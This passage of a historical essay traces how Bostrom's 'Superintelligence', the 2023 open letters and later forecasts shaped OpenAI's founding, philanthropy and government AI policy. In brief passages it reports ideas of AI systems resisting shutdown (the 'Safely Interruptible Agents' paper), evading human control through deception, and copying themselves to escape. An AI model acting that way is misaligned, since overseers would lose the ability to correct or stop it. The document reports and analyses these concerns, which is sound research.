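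The post closely follows the book's reasoning, but Altman did not say that the book had changed his mind, or what he had thought before. He also gave a reason from his own experience as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he had learned that programs often reach their targets in ways nobody predicted. He was also talking to people who already worked on the problem. In the second part, which proposed regulation, he thanked Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, among others, for reading drafts. If the book influenced Altman, it was not his only source, and he could have got the same ideas from talking to people in this community.

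On 25 May Altman wrote to Musk that he had been considering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the email among the founders' correspondence. A month later Altman proposed that the laboratory should make safety "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to the whole plan. They announced OpenAI in December.

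Altman had accepted the warning and concluded that he should build the machine. Bostrom had described that situation as dangerous, because developers with close rivals have a reason to skimp on safety. Some readers took that point from the book, including the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In his online reading notes, *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, he wrote that he found it terrifying that the most careful project was unlikely to win an arms race, and that "move fast and break things" seemed a bad motto for something so powerful. Hogarth later wrote a widely read essay on "God-like AI" and led the British government's AI taskforce.

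The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI has made public unusually good evidence about the founders. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying their shared vision for a non-profit. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that in May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The emails in the collection from May 2015 to September 2016 don't mention Bostrom or his book, and neither do Field's descriptions of founding-era exhibits in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

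OpenAI's founders did discuss DeepMind, which Google had bought in early 2014. In November 2015 Musk suggested naming the new laboratory "Freemind", to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In the same exchange he said that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". By February 2016 he was writing that DeepMind caused him extreme mental stress. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that they feared he might become the dictator.

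Bostrom's book devotes a chapter to whether one project could get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world. OpenAI's founders shared this fear of a single winner, but they could have come to it without him. Musk has often described a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who, he says, called him a "speciesist" for preferring people to machines. Distrust of Google could have been reason enough to start a competing company, even without a theory of superintelligence.

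The literature on AI risk did reach OpenAI's founders in one exchange. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is omitted from the published version, warned Musk that giving away AI research might be dangerous and sent him an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex. Sutskever summarised its argument for the others. If there is a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in AI's ability, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open publication would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer and that OpenAI need not share its science. Musk answered "Yup". The founders took the argument seriously enough to adjust their reasoning, but they got it from a blog post about two weeks old. The phrase "hard takeoff" also comes from Yudkowsky's circle, while Bostrom usually wrote of a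 "fast" takeoff.

These emails don't mention the book, but that is only weak evidence that it was unimportant. The two sides were fighting over control and money, and they released emails relevant to that dispute. OpenAI published some of them to show that Musk had questioned the non-profit structure in 2015. The two founders also had no need to tell each other about a book they had both already recommended in public.

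Testimony given years later is no better as evidence of the book's influence. Jacobs reports in *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails* that Musk told lawyers he avoided launching an AI company until 2023 because the danger of an apocalypse was too great, a view he later called naïve. Yet he had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and given it about $38 million. The book probably helped give the founders a shared way of describing the danger, but rivalry with Google is at least as good an explanation for why they started a laboratory.

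### Oxford's claims for the book

The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study submitted to Britain's 2021 research assessment, contains the fullest list of the book's effects. Oxford had a financial reason to claim as much as it could, because the assessment helps decide how much public money each university gets for research, and the effect of research outside universities made up a quarter of the marks. The case study also covers the work of Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, so some of its claims have little to do with the book.

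| Oxford's claim | Evidence it offers | How far it supports the book's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Over 250,000 copies sold, in 31 languages | Sales and translations up to 2020 | Good evidence of reach; no evidence of changed views |
| Over 7 million people reached | More than 4.8 million views of Bostrom's talk on TED's website and 2.2 million on YouTube | Overstated: these are views, and one person can account for several |
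| Members of the public changed their thinking | Dozens of posts by readers | Believable for those readers, who chose themselves; no guide to the rest |
| A House of Commons committee recommended a standing commission on AI | Testimony by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Bostrom, in March 2016 | Weak: the link is to a colleague's testimony |
| A House of Lords committee recommended more funding for PhD places in AI | Testimony by Bostrom in October 2017 and written evidence from his institute | Very weak: people with no fear of superintelligence want more PhD places |
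| A cross-party parliamentary group recommended more attention to AI abroad | A quotation from another colleague, Allan Dafoe | Very weak: the book plays no visible part |
| DeepMind and OpenAI changed their approach to safety | A joint paper with DeepMind, a joint report with OpenAI, and OpenAI's promise to adopt some of its recommendations | Fairly strong for the institute's work; indirect for the book |
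| Open Philanthropy committed $114,813,767 to AI risk from 2015 | Posts by the foundation and its head that name the book | Strong, though the book was one influence among several |

The Lords committee's item deserves slightly more credit than its row suggests, because the committee also wanted applicants for AI grants to show that they understood how others might misuse their research. That is closer to Bostrom's concerns than PhD places are. But select committees hear many witnesses, and Oxford offers no evidence that the members would have decided differently without Bostrom.

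*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) shows how an idea from this literature became ordinary research. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute considered a machine that learns from rewards and that people sometimes have to stop. Stopping it can reduce its rewards, so it may learn to prevent the interruption. They worked out conditions under which the machine would learn as though nobody was going to interrupt it, and showed that some common learning methods already met them. Their work turned a philosophical worry about shutdown into a mathematical problem, although only for much simpler systems than the ones Bostrom feared.

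Oxford gives no citation count, but it lists the disciplines the book drew in: philosophy, on the moral status of digital minds; political science, on races between countries; and economics, on whether an intelligence explosion would leave most people or machines at subsistence level. Brundage's and Berke's reviews add futures studies and military strategy. Many other people met the ideas second-hand, and sales and citation figures would not include them. In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban published a long two-part article on Wait But Why that relied heavily on Bostrom and spread widely on social media.

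### Open Philanthropy changes its mind

Open Philanthropy gave away money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and recommended about $100 million of grants in 2018. Holden Karnofsky, its head, had written about AI risk before the book came out. In May 2012 he posted a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute on LessWrong and declined to recommend it to donors. One of his main objections was that developers would be more likely to build tools, which answer questions and leave decisions to people, than agents, which pursue goals on their own. He thought this would make the danger much smaller than the institute claimed.

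In August 2015, a report on AI from Karnofsky's foundation recommended *Superintelligence* and, according to the University of Oxford, cited Bostrom throughout. In September 2016, Karnofsky published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. AI risk was one of the three issues, and he gave the book as one of his reasons for changing his mind. This is the only case from these years with an earlier opposing view on record, a dated change of mind, the person's own statement that the book contributed to it, and a large sum of money spent as a result.

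Oxford's summary simplifies Karnofsky's explanation. He wrote that he had assumed AI experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern but had not bothered to publish them. He then got to know the field better, saw how it received *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from the meeting in Puerto Rico. A famous book attacking their complacency should have prompted experts to publish any decisive rebuttal they had. He did not see one, and that was part of how the book influenced him. The lack of a rebuttal was informative only because the book was prominent and respectable enough for experts to feel they should answer it, and here the endorsements and the university press probably did matter.

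Bostrom's 2003 work on "astronomical waste" also influenced the foundation. One of its officers told Oxford in 2020 that the work had been important in the foundation's early thinking about the distant future. In it, Bostrom argues that humanity could one day spread through space and support enormous numbers of people, so preventing extinction matters far more than almost anything else. Khatchadourian reports one of his rough calculations. If there is a 1 percent chance of a future with trillions of digital minds across the cosmos, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percent would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives today. Anyone who accepts such calculations will find even an unlikely danger from AI worth a large budget. Critics reply that the calculations make every present need look trivial beside a tiny probability that nobody can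 estimate.

The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Field describes notes from that September in which Musk's associate Shivon Zilis wrote that Karnofsky was "irked" by talk of turning OpenAI into a for-profit company and had perhaps offered more money if it stayed a non-profit.

### What AI researchers said against it

Many AI researchers thought the book was premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said in March 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem was too distant to work on productively and a distraction from nearer ones, such as lost jobs. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex" but conceded that the field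 would have to face these questions one day. He said nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years.

Bostrom replied that solving the control problem might take longer than building the machine, so a distant date was no reason to wait. Russell argued that the date itself was uncertain and cited nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that eminent scientists can be badly wrong about what is coming in their own field, but it doesn't prove Ng wrong, and AI researchers had a long record of predicting advances too early. Berke noted that experts in the 1970s had also put human-level AI twenty years away.

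Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, told Khatchadourian that the debate was really religious rather than technical. He said people were turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition and dramatising their beliefs with an end-of-days scenario. Lanier had some grounds for this, since Bostrom had been a transhumanist for two decades and had paid a company to freeze his body when he died. But Bostrom's hope of living forever does not make his reasoning about machines wrong.

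Other critics attacked claims Bostrom had not made. Brundage complained that the media were full of mistaken accounts of Bostrom's ideas and of what Musk and Gates had said. Many opinion pieces tried to refute the three men by listing things current AI could not do. The three had argued that keeping a highly intelligent system safe might be difficult enough to justify starting research decades early, and the limits of AI in 2015 do not count against that argument.

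Specialists also disagreed about the book's content. In his essay *Superintelligence*, published in a transhumanist journal, the AI researcher Goertzel (2015) read Bostrom as arguing for heavy regulation and perhaps for restricting advanced AI to a small group of government-approved researchers. Brundage had found almost no concrete proposals in the book.

In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) blamed audiences for turning any complex new idea into a familiar cliché and, for some "bizarre reason", bringing up science fiction whenever the future of machine intelligence is discussed. He and his colleagues were partly responsible. *Superintelligence* describes a machine that makes its paperclips and then takes over the known universe to make sure it has counted them correctly. His colleague Armstrong told a newspaper that an AI ordered to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in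 concrete coffins on heroin drips". Such images spread more easily than a warning that many of the book's points were probably wrong.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had made much of the recent progress possible, talked to Bostrom at the Royal Society in London in 2015. He told Bostrom that he did not expect AI before 2070 and that he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Khatchadourian asked him whether people could control an AI, and he said that less intelligent things did not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton already shared many of Bostrom's fears about control, but he thought AI was decades away and continued his work.

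## Open letters and essays after ChatGPT, 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Within eleven weeks of GPT-4's release, two non-profits had published open letters about the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Ian Hogarth had published essays in *TIME* and the *Financial Times*, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. That spring, Hinton also stopped thinking that human-level AI was as far off as 2070. By November, 28 countries had signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

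The letters and essays followed the products so closely that it is unusually hard to tell which of the two shaped concern about AI. But dated government records show that some official language about losing control of AI predated the letters, and that some was taken directly from them.

### Two letters, two essays and a resignation

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that had held the Puerto Rico meeting eight years earlier, published the first of the texts, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 29 March. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The institute also wanted new regulators, liability for harm, watermarks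 on synthetic media and public money for safety research. Two days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market.

Superintelligence was only part of the letter, which contained four questions, about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the loss of control of civilisation. A person could sign because of any one of them. The psychologist Gary Marcus signed, although he thought human-level AI might be fifty years away. Business Insider counted 1,125 early signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, and the institute's page showed 31,810 in August 2026. Yoshua Bengio signed on the day of release, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila,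 the research institute he founded.

Yudkowsky refused to sign. On the same day, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *TIME* that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which was also reposted on a forum for effective altruists, called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs with no end date and no exception for governments or armies. States would track the specialised chips and be ready to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. He drew the most criticism for saying that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training. He added that people hearing of the problem for the first time deserved an honest account of what solving it would take.

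Hogarth (2023) wrote *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, published on 13 April, for a different readership, potential investors in AI start-ups. He had invested in more than 50 himself. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that learns without supervision and can transform the world around it. He asked companies to cooperate, spend more on alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) and accept government oversight, as Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarised. A later column, which Today in the Markets reposted, reports further proposals that legislators question the heads of the laboratories under oath and that governments set up an international research agency modelled on the particle physics laboratory Cern.

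Hinton announced on 1 May that he had left Google, and told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. Later reports often shorten this explanation, as TechSpot did, and say that he left over his fears about AI. Hinton had not signed the pause letter, partly because he did not want to criticise companies in public while he worked for one of them.

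On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. Bill Gates also signed, as did Eric Horvitz, who had convened the sceptical panel of AI researchers in 2009.

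The statement contains no argument and asks for no law. It could therefore work only as an elite cue, and it gave readers who distrusted the signatories no reason to believe it. Its organisers wrote alongside it that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. An expert who worries privately may stay silent for fear of looking foolish, even if most colleagues worry too. A public list of names removes that reason for silence. The announcement on LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject "further into the overton window", meaning the range of views people can voice without seeming extreme.

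The new models seem to have changed the leading scientists' views more than any of these texts did. Bengio, who had doubted when Bostrom's book appeared that intelligence could rise quickly, explained on Democracy Now! on 1 June why he had changed his mind. He said systems like ChatGPT had reached what was supposed to be a milestone of human-level intelligence, so a danger he had placed many decades ahead might be only a few years off. Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person, with far fewer connections than a brain, which suggested to him that it might have a better way of learning. Neither man credited a book or letter, but both knew the older arguments. Without those arguments, they might have concluded from the chatbots only that AI was becoming useful.

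### The White House briefing, 30 March

The *TIME* essay reached the White House in one day. *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), the official White House transcript, records an exchange between Jean-Pierre and Peter Doocy of Fox News. Doocy began with the pause letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the administration to regulate AI, and asked if it would. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which deals with safety, civil rights and civil liberties. The Biden administration had published it in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

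Doocy then quoted a MIRI expert as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre if she agreed that this did not sound good. She and the reporters laughed, and she complimented his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She replied that there was "a comprehensive process in place", which she mentioned at least five times in the exchange. Doocy also asked if Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, which is not a step in Yudkowsky's argument.

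In the briefing room, Doocy presented Yudkowsky's prediction of human extinction as a certainty. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* prints the original sentence, in which Yudkowsky called extinction the most likely result of building superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions.

Doocy's question is strong evidence of agenda-setting, because he quoted the essay and would hardly have asked it otherwise. Yudkowsky had been making the argument in print since at least 2008, so ChatGPT probably explains why a large magazine published it in 2023. But the administration gave the same answer to a warning that everyone would die as it did to a letter about propaganda and jobs.

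*Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), published in *New Scientist*, opened with the laughter. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, argued that the fear was, unfortunately, not crazy. He wrote that before neural networks began to succeed in 2012, he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime.

### The Senate hearing, 16 May

Seven weeks later, Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recorded speech in an AI imitation of his voice. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* records that Blumenthal read out a sentence from Altman's 2015 blog post calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, "which is really my biggest nightmare".

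The post had nothing to do with jobs, but Altman did not correct him. He said that AI would automate some jobs away and create better ones, and that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". A few minutes later Marcus, testifying beside him, said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Blumenthal invited Altman to reply. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, though two weeks later he signed a statement about it.

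Altman may have thought that superintelligence would sound absurd in a Senate hearing, or he may have preferred not to frighten the people who would regulate his company. He was more specific about remedies, and asked that models above some level of ability require a licence. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for examples of dangerous abilities, he named manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. He also cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for an international body. Later he told Senator John Kennedy that a new agency should test for models that could copy themselves and escape, the closest he came to the subject of his old post.

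Most of the senators had other concerns. Josh Hawley asked about elections and targeted advertising, Marsha Blackburn about songwriters in Tennessee, and Amy Klobuchar about a made-up address that ChatGPT gave for a polling place at a Minnesota church. A press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), put election integrity and company liability in its title. A client memorandum from the law firm Akin Gump (2023) listed the committee's worries as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy and jobs.

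At the hearing, a senator repeated one of the starkest sentences in the literature on AI risk but took it as a remark about unemployment, so counting quotations is an unreliable way to measure the literature's influence. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall companies ever coming to Congress to plead for regulation. Lindsey Graham wanted an agency that issued licences, and Altman and Marcus agreed with him, while IBM's witness preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. By autumn 2026, Congress had not created the agency or a licence.

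### From Hogarth's essay to Bletchley Park

Britain looks like the clearest success for the writers. Hogarth called for governments to restrain the race in April, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak put him in charge of a government taskforce in June, and in November Sunak held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had broken codes. The order of events makes the story less simple:

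- In September 2021 the government's National AI Strategy said that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence".
- On 13 March 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The stated aim was to build up Britain's own abilities in the field.
- On 13 April Hogarth's essay appeared, and on 24 April the government gave the taskforce £100 million.
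- On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The government's account of the meeting mentions "existential threats".
- On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released its statement, and on 7 June Sunak announced the summit.
- On 18 June Sunak appointed Hogarth.

The taskforce was therefore older than the essay, and Sunak had announced the summit before he appointed Hogarth. Hogarth was an investor with no government career, and he may well have got the post because the essay made him known as a critic of the race, but he was also co-author of a widely read annual report on AI. His influence is easier to see in the taskforce's change of purpose. Ministers had designed it to help Britain compete, but it turned to testing other countries' models for danger. In September it took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. Its advisers included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment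 research at OpenAI, and Krueger helped plan its research.

These appointments are a good example of an epistemic community's influence, because officials who needed experts on the loss of control chose from the small group that had been writing about it. In his reading notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hogarth had picked out the danger that the most careful project would lose a race, and this became the theme of his essay. There is better evidence that the book influenced Hogarth than that his essay influenced Sunak.

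The lab heads may have mattered more than any text. Sunak's government wrote of existential threats after talking to the heads of three companies building the technology. Six days later, all three signed the extinction statement. They had read the literature, but Sunak had reason to listen to them whether or not he had read it himself.

### Wording in official texts

In a speech on 26 October, Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence in full. He used the term "super intelligence" and said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk at present, and that some experts thought it would never materialise. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had quoted the same sentence to the European Parliament in September.

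Politicians can speak more freely in speeches than in documents that many governments must agree on. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and the European Union joined on 1 November, does not use the word "extinction". President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days earlier, also does not use it, though the order required companies to tell the government about very large models.

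| Letter or essay | Official text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "the risk of extinction from AI" (Center for AI Safety) | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (Bletchley Declaration) | The harm is still grave, but people survive it |
| "risk loss of control of our civilization" (Future of Life Institute) | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (Bletchley Declaration) | The same worry in technical language |
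| "oversight and tracking" of "large pools of computational capability" (Future of Life Institute) | A duty to report any "large-scale computing cluster" (Biden's order) | Very little |
| "immediately pause for at least 6 months" (Future of Life Institute) | No equivalent | Governments dropped the request |
| "literally everyone on Earth will die" (Yudkowsky) | "a comprehensive process in place" (White House briefing) | The answer avoids the claim |

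Biden's order also counted a model as dangerous if it could help with "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but the order lists it with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the drafters could have got it from the laboratories, academics or the letters. Altman had suggested at the Senate hearing that a threshold of computing power would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, so even the tracking of computers has more than one possible source.

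A film may also have added to Biden's concern about AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain while the order was being prepared. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried before, he saw plenty more to worry about in the film.

### The objection about present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell attacked the Future of Life Institute's pause letter two days after its release. The letter had cited their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) in the same note as Bostrom's book. *Stochastic Parrots* argues that language models string words together without understanding them, absorb prejudice from their training text, and cause environmental and social harm. The four rejected this use of their work and replied that the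 concern should be the companies' practices rather than imaginary "powerful digital minds". They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

The four authors also argued that if people fear the machine, they may stop asking who built it, whose work it copied and who profits. They wanted companies to document and disclose their training data and to be accountable for what their products did, demands that make sense even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

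*Nature* made a related argument that June in an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They said it also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, while people already harmed by biased systems in policing or welfare go unheard. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) had asked whether the one-sentence statement was a marketing ploy.

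The signatories argued that society could address both present harms and future risks. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in the press release that society must deal with the harms people already felt and prepare for worse ones, and elsewhere he described his position as "yes/and" rather than "either/or". TechSpot reported that his organisation's list of risks included bias. The pause letter's defenders could also argue that audits, liability and watermarks would help against fraud and propaganda now. One of them, Bengio, had told Democracy Now! that existing technology could destabilise democracy through disinformation.

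The disagreement is about how scarce attention is, and this may differ among the public, legislators and a summit with a two-day agenda. An experiment published in 2025 found little sign of crowding out among ordinary readers. In the Senate, present harms crowded out extinction, even when the chairman had the sentence about extinction in front of him. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* likewise traced political interest in May 2023 to cheating at school, false information, copyright and jobs.

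The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the critics. Sunak's government focused it on the most advanced models, and more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and academics complained that the people AI affected most had been shut out. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, made the same point in London on the day the summit opened. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She was applying the existential-risk campaigners' word to the harms their critics cared about. The summit's declaration mentioned bias and privacy, but Britain's money went to a body that tested frontier models.

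### The pause and the new institutions

No laboratory paused. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training a successor to GPT-4, but he presented this as the company's existing plan and criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Musk, its most famous signatory, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. The six months ended in September, and the laboratories later trained several generations of more powerful models. Max Tegmark, who led the Future of Life Institute, told the *Guardian* that September that he had not expected the companies to stop. He thought the letter had succeeded because it made people feel free to express a worry they had kept to themselves.

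The institutions outlasted the mood that led governments to create them. At Bletchley, Sunak turned Hogarth's taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and that June his administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and shifted its emphasis towards crime and national security. Ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It was still testing frontier models in 2026. Christiano, who had advised the British taskforce and then headed AI safety at the American institute, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

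The summits continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, but the hosts shifted the emphasis from safety towards investment and economic benefit. In Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The international scientific report that participants at Bletchley had asked Bengio to lead kept to the original focus on the risks of advanced AI. He published its second full edition in February 2026.

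The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence, instead of the six-month pause the institute had sought earlier. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the call for a pause.

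## Situational Awareness and AI 2027: forecasts written as scenarios

Two later texts predicted when superintelligence would arrive, which Bostrom's book and the letters of 2023 had not done. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that predicted superintelligence by 2030 and an American government project to build it. In April 2025 a group led by another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a company that builds superintelligence, with one ending in which people lose control of it and one in which they keep it. Vice-President JD Vance seems to have read *AI 2027* within seven weeks of its publication.

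A treatise like Bostrom's sets out what would follow if certain assumptions held. The writer of a scenario also has to decide which company builds superintelligence first, in which month, and how China reacts. Readers can picture such a story easily and check it against events, but it is unlikely to come true in full. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the last, the chance that they all happen is only about 35 percent. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts this trade-off. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses in detail is still valuable. Detail also tends to make a story feel more believable, so readers can end up more certain of it than its writers were.

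### Aschenbrenner's national project

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) starts from trends in AI progress, which he measures in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). By his count, the computing power behind the leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms add about as much again. Together they give a tenfold gain each year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. He adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which covers changes that turn a chatbot into an agent that can work on its own. He argues that AI went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that another jump of that size by 2027 would plausibly produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

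In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the intelligence explosion comes next. Hundreds of millions of copies of such a system could do AI research, and he thinks they could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress is a 100,000-fold improvement.

The weak point in the argument is the step from computing power to ability. Analysts can count chips and power stations, but nobody has a scale for measuring the distance between a preschooler and a high-school student, or how much computing power the next jump needs. Two months after the essays appeared, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that their claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

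In the essay *The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI hacks critical systems or officials discover Chinese spies in the laboratories. In his scenario, the government has its own AI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress pays for trillions of dollars' worth of chips and power. The intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029. He does not think the government needs to nationalise the laboratories, and suggests it might deal with them as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

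He argues that private companies should not build superintelligence alone. They cannot keep out Chinese spies, and a chief executive with sole command of such a system might be able to overthrow the government. Companies would also struggle to slow down together if safety tests gave ambiguous results. He has no faith in a treaty with China either, calling the idea "fanciful" in *The Free World Must Prevail*. A country that broke the treaty could win a decisive military advantage before anyone stopped it, so each side would fear that the other was about to cheat. He wants the democracies to get far ahead instead, because a two-year lead would let them stop for six months to make their systems safe, while a two-month lead would not.

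Aschenbrenner therefore takes the control problem seriously and uses it as an argument for racing. He differs from Yudkowsky mainly in thinking that alignment can be solved in the time a lead would provide, though he says failure could easily be catastrophic.

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". However, he also calls the project the only sane option and argues that the government should start early, so officials could easily take his prediction as advice. He also had money at stake. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

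### The call for a Manhattan Project

Ivanka Trump, whose father was then running for president, recommended the essays on social media in September 2024. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale quotes her as calling them "an excellent and important read" and treats the endorsement as a sign of their reach in American policy. Two months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, much the same kind of project that Aschenbrenner had predicted.

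The resemblance and the order of events do not establish that he influenced the commission. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how China might infiltrate such a project, cites the commission, Ivanka Trump's post and the essays side by side. That is evidence that people in this field read all three together in 2025, but not of what the commissioners had read in 2024. The commissioners had other reasons to think in these terms, since their job is to warn Congress about China and the Manhattan Project comparison was already familiar. Altman had suggested a Manhattan Project for AI to Musk in 2015. An early draft of the recommendation, or a commissioner's account of where it came from, would be much better evidence.

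In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, published a paper with Alexandr Wang of the AI company Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation had released the one-sentence statement on extinction. They argued that a government-backed rush to AGI could backfire, and proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead (Fortune, 2025).

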